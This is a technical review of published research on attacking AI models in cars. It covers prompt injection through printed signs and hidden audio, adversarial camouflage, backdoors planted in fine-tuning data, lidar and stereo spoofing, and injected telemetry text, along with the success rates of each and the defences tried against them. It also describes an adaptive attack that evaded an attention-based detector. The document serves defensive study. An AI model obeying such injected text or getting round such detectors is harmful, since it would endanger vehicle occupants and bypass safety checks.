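CHAI assumes an attacker who knows a lot about the target, whereas *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes one who can't query the deployed system and doesn't know what its user has asked. In the paper's attack, PPIA, the attacker chooses the wording in advance by testing how reliably a separate model can read it. The attacker then uses a public vision encoder to estimate which parts of the scene will attract the target's attention, and places an everyday object carrying the text there.

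The attacker knows the system's name. In a small preliminary test, Ling and colleagues gave four models the same name and asked them to count stoplights in a picture that also contained a written instruction. Two of the models followed the instruction when it mentioned no name, none did when it used the wrong name, and all four did when it used the right one. A carmaker could therefore give its model a private name that differs from the product's, which would cost almost nothing. This would be a partial defence at best, because two of the models followed the instruction even without a name.

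The main simulation covered ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all from the GPT-4o generation or earlier. The researchers wrote more than 100 requests for the models to answer questions, plan tasks or navigate, and ran them in a simulated city and simulated interiors. For navigation in the city, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on seven of the ten models. The lowest rate was 31%, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers think may be worse at reading text in images.

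These rates use a generous definition of success. Ling and colleagues counted any reply that contained the attacker's target word, so a reply that mentioned a sign with an instruction to stop would count even if the model's final decision was to continue.

They also tested six of the models on a ground vehicle in an office, elsewhere inside a building and on an outdoor road. The vehicle sent pictures to a server, where the model chose from a short list of actions such as stopping or turning, and the server drove the vehicle accordingly. Overall success ranged from 80% for Llama 3.2 90B to 98% for three others. This set-up links the model's answer to real movement, but the scores still depend on the words in the reply.

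The rates fell sharply when the text became harder to read.

| Condition on the ground vehicle | Lowest of six models (%) | Highest of six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 m away | 81 | 99 |
| Text 3 m away | 50 | 89 |
| Text 5 m away | 5 | 36 |
| Camera at 45° to the text | 53 | 82 |
| Camera at 60° to the text | 3 | 31 |
| Night | 55 | 97 |
| Strong blur from rough ground | 25 | 55 |

Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as highly robust to changes in viewing angle is fair up to about 45°, but the results at 60° contradict it. Darkness made surprisingly little difference to most of the models.

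Burbano and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could also follow signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which might make an attack less obvious to passers-by who read only English. Ling and colleagues found that the effect of switching languages depended on the model. GPT-4o's attack success rate fell only from 95% in English to 87 or 88% in Chinese, French and Spanish, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 98% to between 19 and 24%. An attacker who wanted to use another language to hide a sign's meaning from bystanders would therefore need to know which model the target used.

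Ling and colleagues tried four defences. Two instructed the model to ignore text in the environment, either all of it or only text that was irrelevant or potentially harmful. The other two used optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds text in an image, to mask either all text or only certain keywords. All four reduced the attack's success. Masking all text worked best, but it also removed the genuine signs that a vehicle needs. Keyword masking was easier to evade because the attacker's text need not contain obviously malicious words. Burbano and colleagues argue that filtering text and requiring instructions to be authenticated work only in tightly controlled settings.

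### When the sign changes the description

A sign can also mislead a vehicle indirectly, by corrupting a description of the scene that another part of the system relies on. *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) studied this with text on objects such as whiteboards and billboards. Its attack, PI3D, searches for a position and angle at which the object misleads the model but still looks as if it belongs there. In one example, a whiteboard made a model describe a suburban street as a library.

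Li and Chen used a stricter definition of success than Ling and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful only if the model repeated the false description on the board or changed its account of the scene because of it, not if it merely mentioned the text.

The researchers tested the attack in a virtual office, home and suburb, and then with real objects in similar locations. In the real locations, it succeeded in 55.8% of frames with GPT-4o mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The outdoor rates were lower, at 50.3% and 43.3%, which they attributed to uncontrolled light and more complex surroundings. Many of the 216 frames were altered copies of others, with added blur or changes in brightness, for example, so the results rest on fewer than 216 independent frames.

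Li and Chen tested five defences in the virtual scenes. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 63–65% of the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image reduced this to 43–49%, and a more specialised prompt to 41–43%. Another defence, which asked the model to output a code word if the image contained instructions, missed every attack and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean images.

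The remaining two defences used the geometry of the scene. One looked for objects that floated or faced an implausible direction, and cut the attacks' success rate to about 40%. The other compared consecutive frames to check that an object's position and size changed naturally as the camera moved, but about half of the attacks still worked. Physical signs are hard for any defence based on consistency to detect, because they move through the camera's view exactly as they should.

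A false description of a street is less immediately dangerous than a command to drive at someone, but it could still matter if the VLM passes hints to a planner, as Waymo's does. Li and Chen did not connect their models to a planner, so what a vehicle would do with the false description is unknown.

### What carries over to road cars

The studies give good reason to think that a general-purpose VLM driving a vehicle on its own would be vulnerable to printed signs. Production cars differ from this setup in several ways, some of which could help an attacker.

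Distance is probably the largest practical obstacle. PPIA's success rate had fallen to 36% or less at 5 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about a third of a second. A larger sign would work from further away, but the required size grows quickly. In the city simulation, most models rarely followed the text when the object carrying it filled 5% of the picture, and almost none did at 3%. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view and a widescreen frame, 5% of the picture at 20 metres is about 15 square metres, the size of a small billboard. Cameras with higher resolution or a narrower view could read smaller signs, unless the system shrinks the image before the model receives it.

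Most of the tests also measured one decision at a time, whereas a car makes many as it approaches a sign. Suppose a sign works on 82% of frames and errors in different frames are independent. If five wrong answers in a row are needed to redirect the car, the sign succeeds about 37% of the time. If one wrong answer out of five is enough, it succeeds almost every time. In practice, consecutive frames look alike, so a model that misreads one is likely to misread the next. Requiring several matching answers would therefore probably help less than this calculation suggests.

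A closed-loop test would answer the question more directly, because the model's output would move the vehicle and so change the model's next input. This feedback could strengthen or weaken the attack. Ling and colleagues point out that text gets larger and clearer as a vehicle drives towards it. However, the obstacle also gets larger and clearer, and an independent braking system might stop the car regardless of the model's output.

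Burbano and colleagues built a closed-loop version of their landing task in a flight simulator, but for a drone. Chang and colleagues later repeated the landing attack on a Qwen model, which chose the unsafe rooftop in the example they show. For cars, *ReasonBreak* (2026) includes closed-loop runs of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that reasons in text before it plans a path. However, the researchers corrupted the model's text input and left the camera images unchanged. At each step of the closed-loop runs, they applied one random corruption without searching for one that worked, so the runs are closer to a test of faulty input than of a determined attack.

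Another difference is that DriveLM's questions went to general-purpose models with no special training for driving. A carmaker's model has seen far more road scenes and may have learned to ignore most roadside text, but it may just as well have learned to obey anything that resembles a temporary road sign. None of the sign experiments shows which it has learned.

Keeping the system prompt secret would probably not help much, because PPIA worked without knowledge of the user's request, and the question put to a driving model hardly changes anyway. Keeping the model private might help more, since CHAI's attacker has to test signs on the target model, and its results on new images come from that same model. However, PPIA succeeded against models from four companies using wording chosen without querying them, which suggests that a sign can work on a model the attacker has never tested.

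GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and PPIA's ten models are all old by the standards of late 2026, and results for slightly newer models show no clear trend. In Li and Chen's virtual scenes, the attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash about 58 to 62% of the time, close to the rates for the older models. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful instructions written on walls and other surfaces around simulated robots, and found a higher success rate for Qwen3-VL (75%) than for GPT-4o (59%). But in the comparison by Chang and colleagues, text had almost no effect on GPT-5. None of these studies tested signs against models from late 2026, though others may have.

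The closest test on production cars examined ordinary sign recognition. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving two vehicles from leading brands past signs with an altered appearance, ten times in each scenario. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs overall, making the vehicles' displays show a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning. The researchers scored what the displays showed, not how the cars drove. The test shows that a roadside object can fool the cameras and software in a car already on sale. But it tested misclassification, and no public test has examined whether a production driving system would follow a written order.

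## Can altered pixels, LiDAR signals or telemetry carry instructions?

Altered pixels can carry instructions, although most pixel attacks built for driving models only make the model misinterpret the scene. Attackers can also feed false measurements to lidar, radar and stereo cameras, but as of December 2026 there was no known public test in which these sensors delivered an instruction. Telemetry is a plausible route because it sometimes includes text that outsiders can write, but this also seems to be untested on a vehicle.

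*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an injected instruction as one that makes the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's. With a false observation, the model still does its developer's task, but with wrong facts. A car that brakes for a nonexistent vehicle, for example, is braking as designed. Defenders need to know which problem they have because each needs its own defence, and a filter that looks for commands won't catch a false distance.

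### Perturbations, patches and camouflage

Computed image attacks differ in where the attacker puts the pattern. A perturbation in the narrow sense changes pixels across a digital image, so the attacker usually needs access to the camera feed. A patch is a visible pattern confined to one area, which the attacker can print. Camouflage covers the whole surface of an object, such as a car's bodywork, so that it works from more angles.

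Early attacks on driving VLMs perturbed the models' inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added noise to the images that three research models received. They computed the noise to work with several phrasings of the same question and from a moving viewpoint. With full access to the models, they lowered DriveLM's overall score by 16.97% and that of Dolphins, a VLM trained for driving, by 9.64%. The attack's formula includes an answer chosen by the attacker, but these scores measure how much worse the answers became, not how often the model gave the chosen one.

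Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, review this work and a black-box successor, Cascaded Adversarial Disturbance, which aimed to disrupt a model's chain of driving decisions. They argue that digital noise of this kind is hard to reproduce on a road. Their own attack computes a paint pattern for a whole car, which makes the vectors that leave the vision encoder as different as possible from those for an ordinary car. The attack succeeds if, for every question t,

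F(x_adv, t) ≠ F(x, t)

where F is the model's answer, x is the normal image and x_adv is the image with the painted car. This condition requires the answer to change but doesn't specify the new answer, so the paint carries no instruction.

The researchers tested the paint on Dolphins and compared it with other attacks.

| Attack on Dolphins | Planning (% success) | Prediction (%) | Perception (%) |
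|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture on the car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise across the whole image | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| DGA, a patch made for aerial detectors | 28 | 20 | 10 |
| RAUCA, an earlier camouflage | 14 | 40 | 18 |
| Universal Camouflage Attack | 78 | 56 | 28 |

The new pattern clearly did best, with an average success rate of 54%, but all the test images came from CARLA, a driving simulator. The virtual cameras looked down at the car at angles of 22.5° to 67.5°. A following car would see it from almost level, and the attack weakened as the angle became shallower. Success also fell from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10 metres. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works mainly when the attacker has the model's parameters, which an outsider is unlikely to have for a carmaker's private model.

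Keeping a model's parameters private may protect it less if it uses a public vision encoder. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which physical patches transferred well between three driving models, especially between those that shared a CLIP-based encoder.

### An attack on video

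Their own attack, published in October 2026, targets models that process video. The attacker first picks the frames that best match a description of the video and alters only the objects in them. The attacker then alters moving regions to weaken the similarity between neighbouring frames, which video models rely on to follow events. The researchers computed the changes on two public models and then ran the altered videos through three others, so this was a black-box test.

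| Target model | BDD100K, first stage only (%) | BDD100K, both stages (%) | nuScenes, first stage only (%) | nuScenes, both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 32.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.0 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 46.9 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

The researchers used 800 videos from BDD100K, a collection of real driving footage, and 85 scenes from nuScenes.

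These percentages depend on a loose definition of success. Bin Jahlan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's descriptions before and after it shared less than half their words. A model can reword a description without getting anything wrong, and they did not measure how much two descriptions of the same unaltered video would differ. The camouflage study suggests that this difference could be large. When Kong and colleagues put a random texture on the car, none of the answers counted as a successful attack, yet the average similarity of their wording to the original fell from 1.00 to about 0.60. Kong and colleagues used other measures of similarity, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

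The second stage probably has a real effect on the two general-purpose models, since their rates rose sharply on the same measure. The change in meaning could also matter in some cases. For example, before the attack, Dolphins described a car that moved forward and then stopped, but afterwards it described only a car driving forward.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training on driving scenes made Dolphins more resistant. Dolphins also has a different architecture from the other two models, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. The attack made descriptions diverge but did not give the model a new task. The attacker must also alter the video after the camera records it, and someone with that much access to a vehicle might have easier ways to cause harm.

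### When pixels do carry an instruction

Besides causing errors, computed pixels can make an agent adopt an attacker's plan. Chang and colleagues did this to an image-editing agent, using access to a model's parameters. Nothing about driving models rules out the same attack, but the driving studies above did not attempt it.

An attacker without the model's parameters has a harder job. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, generated a picture of someone carrying out a malicious instruction, then adjusted a harmless image so that public vision encoders would represent it much like that picture. They concluded that the image alone might not give precise control over the agent's output, so their full attack also added text to the user's command and planted an instruction in a document or web page that the agent would read. A bystander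 can't edit a driver's request, so the full attack wouldn't work from the roadside.

Faint lettering is a simpler way to hide an instruction in an image. In *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, Davison (2026) reports that the security company DeepKeep hid text in images, for example as white letters on a white background. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible to some extent. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page and the model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker. DeepKeep also found that distorting the text's perspective could defeat OCR scanners while leaving the text readable to the model.

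The report gives no success rates, and the images were digital files in a code repository. Glare, camera capture and video compression would probably erase white-on-white lettering. Slanted text is more relevant to vehicles, because a moving camera captures most signs at an angle. A defence that relies on a separate text scanner could miss words that the driving model can read.

### A jailbreak on transport questions

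In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) used altered images to make two older models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, answer harmful questions. They computed changes to an image that made the models more likely to produce a set of harmful sentences, while a second term in the calculation kept the image close to the original. In one test, they used 130 target responses to alter the image and then asked 150 questions about transport. The share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful rose from 30.00% to 75.33% for BLIP-2 and from 46.67% to 84.67% for MiniGPT-4.

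This is a jailbreak, not an injection, because the request comes from the user, who in the paper's example asks how to roll through stop signs without traffic cameras detecting it. Neither model controlled a vehicle. A stranger could in theory plant such an image where someone else's model would process it, but Mia and Amini did not test this.

The results are also weaker than the percentages suggest. In BLIP-2's example answer with the altered image, the driver is told to come to a complete stop, which is of little use to someone who wants to avoid stopping. Mia and Amini describe the changes as imperceptible, but the altered image scored only 0.474 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

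### Graffiti that only a tampered model recognises

Graffiti can trigger a backdoor planted during training. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, demonstrated this on two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes. They altered 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the examples used to fine-tune it. Each altered example combined computer-generated graffiti on a wall with a question translated into another language, and trained the model to respond with the attacker's output.

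| Trigger present | Smaller model, average success (%) | Larger model, average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.00 | 11.67 |
| Translated question only | 85.00 | 95.00 |
| Both | 86.67 | 90.00 |

The graffiti contributed little, and on the larger model the attack worked slightly better without it. An attacker using graffiti would therefore also need access to the training data and a way to change the language of the question, and in a driving system the question usually comes from the developer. The paper's success rates before averaging are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 20 test cases.

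Unlike a written sign, the graffiti carries no instruction that an untampered model could read, so removing readable text from the camera image would not help. Testing the model's ordinary performance might not reveal the tampering either, because the tampered models matched or beat the clean ones on most measures of answer quality and almost never produced the attacker's output without the trigger.

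### What lidar, radar and ultrasound spoofing achieves

Other sensors measure distance and movement instead of recording a picture. Lidar, for example, times how long a laser pulse takes to return and calculates

r = c Δt / 2

where r is the distance, c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay. A pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds implies an object about 15 metres away. An attacker who sends a false pulse at the right moment can therefore create a point where there is nothing. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), an earlier survey, describes an experiment in which signals re-sent from another position made a lidar detect two "ghost walls". It also covers attacks with false ultrasound and radar signals.

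*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares the access and skill an attacker needs for each sensor.

| Sensor | What it reports | Access needed | Skill or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images | Line of sight | Low, such as a printed patch |
| Lidar | Three-dimensional points | Physical or remote, by laser | Medium, a calibrated laser |
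| Radar | Distance, speed, angle | Remote, by radio | Medium to high, a programmable radio |
| Ultrasound | Short distances | Close to the vehicle | Low |

Gupta and Passerone describe the "frustum attack", which adds false lidar points while keeping the lidar and camera data consistent, so comparing the two sensors won't expose every false object. In another experiment, 3D-printed shapes, rather than a laser, made detection models report vehicles.

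These sensors don't output words, but software can later turn their measurements into text. According to Gupta and Passerone, a vehicle's perception software typically produces a list of objects with labels, positions and speeds. Some systems may convert that list into text for a language model. A false cluster of lidar points could then reach the model as a sentence about a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with nothing to show that the vehicle does not exist.

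This would still be a false observation. The attacker influences which object appears and where, but the software picks the label from a fixed list and writes the sentence. The attacker could probably make a car stop or change lanes this way, but couldn't tell a cabin assistant to send a message. This path from laser to sentence is an inference from how the parts work. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) notes that little research has examined how language models in transport cope with tampered data, and that most of it concerns vision models.

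Two other designs could give an attacker more freedom. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) describes a model that takes in three-dimensional points directly, as vectors placed inside the user's message. An attacker who could control those points precisely enough might push the model towards a chosen answer, much as computed pixels do. The paper also tests a design in which software draws the points as pictures and gives those to the model. Raised or reflective letters on an object might then be readable in the lidar data. Both possibilities are speculative, since the paper deals with recognising single objects and does not test an attack.

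### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two images and measuring how far it shifts between them. The distance is

Z = f B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

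C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n s)

for any whole number n, where C measures how badly point x in one image matches a candidate in the other. Several shifts fit about equally well, and the software may choose the wrong one. Suppose fB is 200 and the true shift is 20 pixels, which puts the object 10 metres away. If the pattern repeats every 5 pixels, a shift of 25 looks just as good and would put it at 8 metres.

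Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system judge part of the car to be closer than it was (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team ran simulations and tests with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site, and found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models.

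The university says a small pattern in the right place can be enough for an attack, but a simple one may not be. *DepthVanish* describes a test in which a patch with plain repetition gave a distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, so the attack needed a more structured pattern. Fences and other regular objects can also cause errors with no attacker present, so manufacturers have a reason to fix the problem even if they consider an attack unlikely.

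The stripes change the measured distance but do not give a language model a command. A model that later received the distance would have no way to detect the error, and a car could brake because of the stripes without using a language model.

### Text fields in telemetry

Telemetry is mostly numbers, and a false number is another false observation. For instance, the 2021 survey describes false GPS signals that made a vehicle leave its route. Some records also contain words, such as place names, the names of paired phones or delivery notes typed by drivers. If software passes the whole record to a language model, whoever wrote those words has put text in the model's input.

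Outsiders can control some of these fields. flyingpenguin's undated blog post *Easy BlueTooth Car Hack* describes someone who changed their phone's Bluetooth name to look like an on-screen prompt. A driver in a car park took the name for an instruction from the car and accepted the connection. The trick fooled a person, not a model, but it shows that a stranger nearby can put text of their choice into a car's data. Attackers might be able to do the same with place names if a map accepts business names from the public.

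Developers may overlook text fields that look harmless. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* makes this point about A2A, a protocol that lets AI agents exchange messages. A2A's name, description and metadata fields accept any text, and developers may not check them as they would check user input. The same could easily happen with a field called "device name".

Experiments support parts of this route. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested whether a robot's language model would follow text added to its observation data while its task instruction stayed the same. The paper describes its success rates as an upper bound because the text was inserted directly instead of being read by a camera. That caveat matters less for telemetry, where text is already digital.

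*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that a short injected phrase could override what a driving VLM saw, and lists infotainment systems, user profiles and navigation software among the possible sources. However, the researchers put the phrase directly into the prompt rather than sending it through any of those sources. The phrase made the model reply with a nonsense word, which a vehicle could reject if it accepted only valid driving commands.

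A subtler change could be harder to detect. In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), researchers added one false entry to the memory of a simulated vehicle assistant built on Llama 3.1. According to the entry, the car had minor internal problems and should stay below a certain speed. Across eight driving scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, although the driver's requests had not changed. The system's safety check approved the new speeds because it screened only for physically unsafe ones.

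That entry was partly a false fact and partly an instruction, and free text makes it easy to combine the two. The researchers wrote it directly into the assistant's memory, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could get it there. No known public test has traced hostile text from a real telemetry field into a vehicle's language model, so the complete route remains an inference. A developer could test it fairly easily by putting harmless marker text in each field and checking whether it reaches the model.

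## Can hidden sound take over a cabin assistant?

Hidden sound can take over the type of model that newer voice assistants use, but no public test seems to have shown this with a production car's assistant. In the most thorough laboratory study, altered recordings made audio-language models do what the attacker wanted 79 to 96% of the time on average. The researchers had access to the models' parameters and supplied the recordings as files instead of playing them aloud. Other teams have played hidden sounds through the air, but mostly in rooms and over short distances.

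### How outside sound reaches the assistant

Much of the risk comes from sources inside the cabin. These include passengers, phones, the radio and streamed audio. *SIEVE* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) adds downloaded music from untrusted sources and callers whose voices come through the car's speakers over Bluetooth. A malicious passenger could also leave behind a device that emits sounds people can't hear.

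Sound can also come from outside the car. *BarrierBypass* (2023) studies a loudspeaker that plays ordinary spoken commands through a physical barrier to an assistant in a home, office or hotel room. Compared with these rooms, a car with an open window would probably be easier to attack when parked but harder when moving. *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a scenario in which one car uses an ultrasonic speaker to send inaudible commands to another. The attacking car would have to stay directly behind its target or very close to it.

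If an assistant can open a voice message or summarise a podcast, the model receives the recording as a file rather than through the cabin microphones. This is the easiest route for a hidden signal, because no loudspeaker, road noise or microphone distorts it.

The hostile sound can take three forms. An audible command is ordinary speech, which the occupants can hear but may not notice in an advertisement or a song. A near-ultrasonic command is speech shifted to frequencies at or above the upper limit of human hearing, and the microphone turns it back into speech. A hidden perturbation is a computed change to ordinary sound that people may hear as slight noise or echo.

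A phone lying in the car could deliver a near-ultrasonic command, but FM radio and most phone calls could not. FM radio removes frequencies above about 15 kHz, and most phone calls carry an even narrower range.

If an assistant waits for a wake word, an attacker also has to wake it before it will act. This may not be hard, since assistants sometimes wake by mistake. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) identifies sounds that accidentally trigger smart speakers and points out that attackers could combine them with hidden audio to wake a device without drawing attention.

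### Why AudioHijack works without knowing the request

Chen and colleagues call their attack on audio-language models AudioHijack. The attacker is a third party who can alter a recording but can't see or change what the user asks about it. The researchers also assume the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, which they consider realistic because many developers publish their models or closely related ones.

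The unknown request is a real difficulty. A sound tuned to one request often fails with another, because the model pays more attention to the new request and less to the recording. The researchers therefore tuned each sound on many requests at once, looking for an altered recording x̂ that minimises

average over requests c of L( M(x̂, c), r )

where M(x̂, c) is the model's response to the recording and request c, r is the response the attacker wants, and L measures how far apart the two are. A sound that does well on this average can't depend on the wording of any single request. The researchers also rewarded sounds that drew the model's attention away from the request and towards the recording.

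They tested the effect of each step on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Sounds tuned without this variety of requests worked on 18 to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour and whether they used the attention step. Sounds tuned on many requests always worked on more than 77%, and the attention step added 1 to 14 percentage points to their success rate.

AudioHijack hides its changes to a recording by shaping them like the echo of a room instead of adding hiss. Altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, while the better of two conventional methods scored 2.23. But the researchers compared their altered recordings with copies of the originals that already had a natural echo, and they did not run a listening test. The scores suggest that the altered speech would sound like an ordinary recording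 from a slightly echoing room, but they don't prove that nobody would notice the change.

### What the hijacked models did

The attack tried to make the models claim that they couldn't hear the audio, refuse ordinary requests, state falsehoods, pass on malicious links, adopt a strange persona or misuse tools. Chen and colleagues usually altered a 15-second recording and tested it with 100 requests that they had not used to tune it. Three other language models judged whether each response showed the intended misbehaviour. For tool misuse, the researchers checked whether the model made the right call and whether the call ran.

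The tool tests are the most relevant to a cabin assistant that can send messages or operate parts of the car. Three of the 13 models could use tools. The table shows their results when the attacker's target was an ordinary sentence.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 (% success) | Phi-4-Multimodal (%) | Voxtral-Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Download a file | 86 | 78 | 89 |
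| Read the calendar, then email it | 95 | 83 | 59 |

Voxtral-Mini did worst on the last task because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The two-step task also had the lowest average, 79%.

A short recording leaves less room for the hidden signal, but the attack still worked at least 63% of the time with 7.5 seconds of speech. Long recordings dilute the signal. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, Google's small Gemma-3n model responded that the audio was empty in 97% of trials, but the rate fell to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised the rate to 89%, so an attacker could leave most of a podcast unchanged.

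### Attacks on commercial voice agents

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. They altered the recordings using open models on their own computers, then submitted them through the companies' APIs.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4 (% success) | Mistral Voxtral Mini (%) | Mistral Voxtral Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
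| Claims it can't hear | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The first two agents are closely related to open models that the researchers used to make the sounds. Voxtral Small is a better guide to how the attack might transfer to a carmaker's private model, because it shares an audio encoder with the open model but has a different language model. The attack was weaker on Voxtral Small but still caused tool misuse in 41% of trials. A public audio encoder may therefore make a private model easier to attack, as a public vision encoder can.

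These figures probably overstate how well the attack works, because for each misbehaviour the researchers chose 50 attempts that had already succeeded on the open models. They also say that the attack still transfers poorly between unrelated model families. The tests covered models and simple agents, not phones, smart speakers or cars. They did not include Google's Gemini, the assistant that GM is rolling out.

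### Defences against AudioHijack

The simplest defence was a warning in the prompt, with an example of an injected instruction and an order to ignore anything similar. On Voxtral-Mini, it lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six misbehaviours. It worked somewhat better against the other two, refusals and malicious links.

The researchers next had the model check whether its response matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean recordings. It missed almost every case in which the model refused or replied that it heard nothing, because those replies look normal. At that false alarm rate, a driver would get an unnecessary warning about once in every 25 requests and would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

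Two other detectors tested whether the audio was fragile. One hid part of the recording and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. It scored between 0.71 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other distorted the sound, for example by filtering it or changing its sampling rate, and scored below 0.6. The researchers think such distortions do little to remove an echo-like change.

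The most effective detector looked at the model's attention, which the attack deliberately shifts. For each response, it calculated

D = W_audio − W_request

where W_audio and W_request hold the attention that the response paid to the recording and to the request in each part of the model. A simple classifier then separated normal patterns from suspicious ones. It reached a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of its alarms were correct, and a recall of 0.93, meaning that it caught 93% of attacks.

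Chen and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that shifted the model's attention less. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore evade it almost a third of the time.

High precision in a test can also overstate how reliable the detector's alarms would be in everyday use. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. If only one recording in every 10,000 were altered, it would raise roughly 200 false alarms for each attack it caught. The detector also needs access to the model's internal attention weights, which a carmaker that rents its model from another company may not have.

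### Hidden perturbations played aloud

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone each change a sound, which can destroy a finely tuned perturbation. Researchers overcame this for older speech recognisers. *Imperio* (2019) describes perturbations that worked across a broad range of rooms, although people could hear some of them as meaningless noise.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, did the same with Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. They played a four-second noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. An ordinary perturbation never worked after being played and recorded this way, but one designed to tolerate timing shifts, background noise and lost frequencies worked every time.

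The 100% figure needs some caution because it comes from ten responses per setting, and the researchers don't report the distance between the devices or the noise level in the room. A response counted as a success if it contained the attacker's words, such as "Hey Qwen". No real assistant woke up or carried out a command. The attacker also needed the model's parameters, as with AudioHijack.

The same study tested noise that stops a model from understanding its user. In a digital test on 2,000 speech clips, the model's transcripts of the noisy clips differed from those of the clean clips by 55% of words on average, compared with 21% for random noise of the same strength. The attack also worked in examples played through the air, where the model transcribed a sentence about Peter crouching in a front seat as one about a "dino". This would mostly be a nuisance for a driver, but it needs less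 precision than making the model say something specific.

### Near-ultrasonic commands

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, used a different weakness, which lies in the microphone. A perfect microphone would produce a signal proportional to the sound that reaches it. A real one behaves more like

S_out = k₁ S_in + k₂ S_in² + …

where S_in is the incoming sound, S_out is the electrical signal, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the hardware. The squared term mixes high frequencies together and produces new ones at the differences between them. With the right signal, those differences form speech. People near the loudspeaker hear nothing unusual, but the assistant receives a spoken sentence.

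The researchers measured how typical equipment distorts such signals and corrected for the distortion in advance, so they could send long prompts from an ordinary loudspeaker. They recorded the playback on common devices. In most tests, a speech recogniser transcribed the recording and passed the text to a language model. The prompts were jailbreaks, and the table shows how often xAI's Grok-4 complied.

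| Condition | Did not refuse (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 m away, facing the microphone | 78 |
| 4 m away | 76 |
| 1 m away, at 90° | 70 |
| Background sound at 50 dB | 72–78 |
| Background sound at 60 dB | 76 |

Four metres is enough to cover every seat in an ordinary car. The noise tests are weaker evidence that the attack would work on the road, since 60 dB is about the level of conversation and a car at motorway speed is often louder. High frequencies also fade quickly in air, and closed windows block them well. An attack from a phone in the cabin therefore looks much more practical than one from another vehicle.

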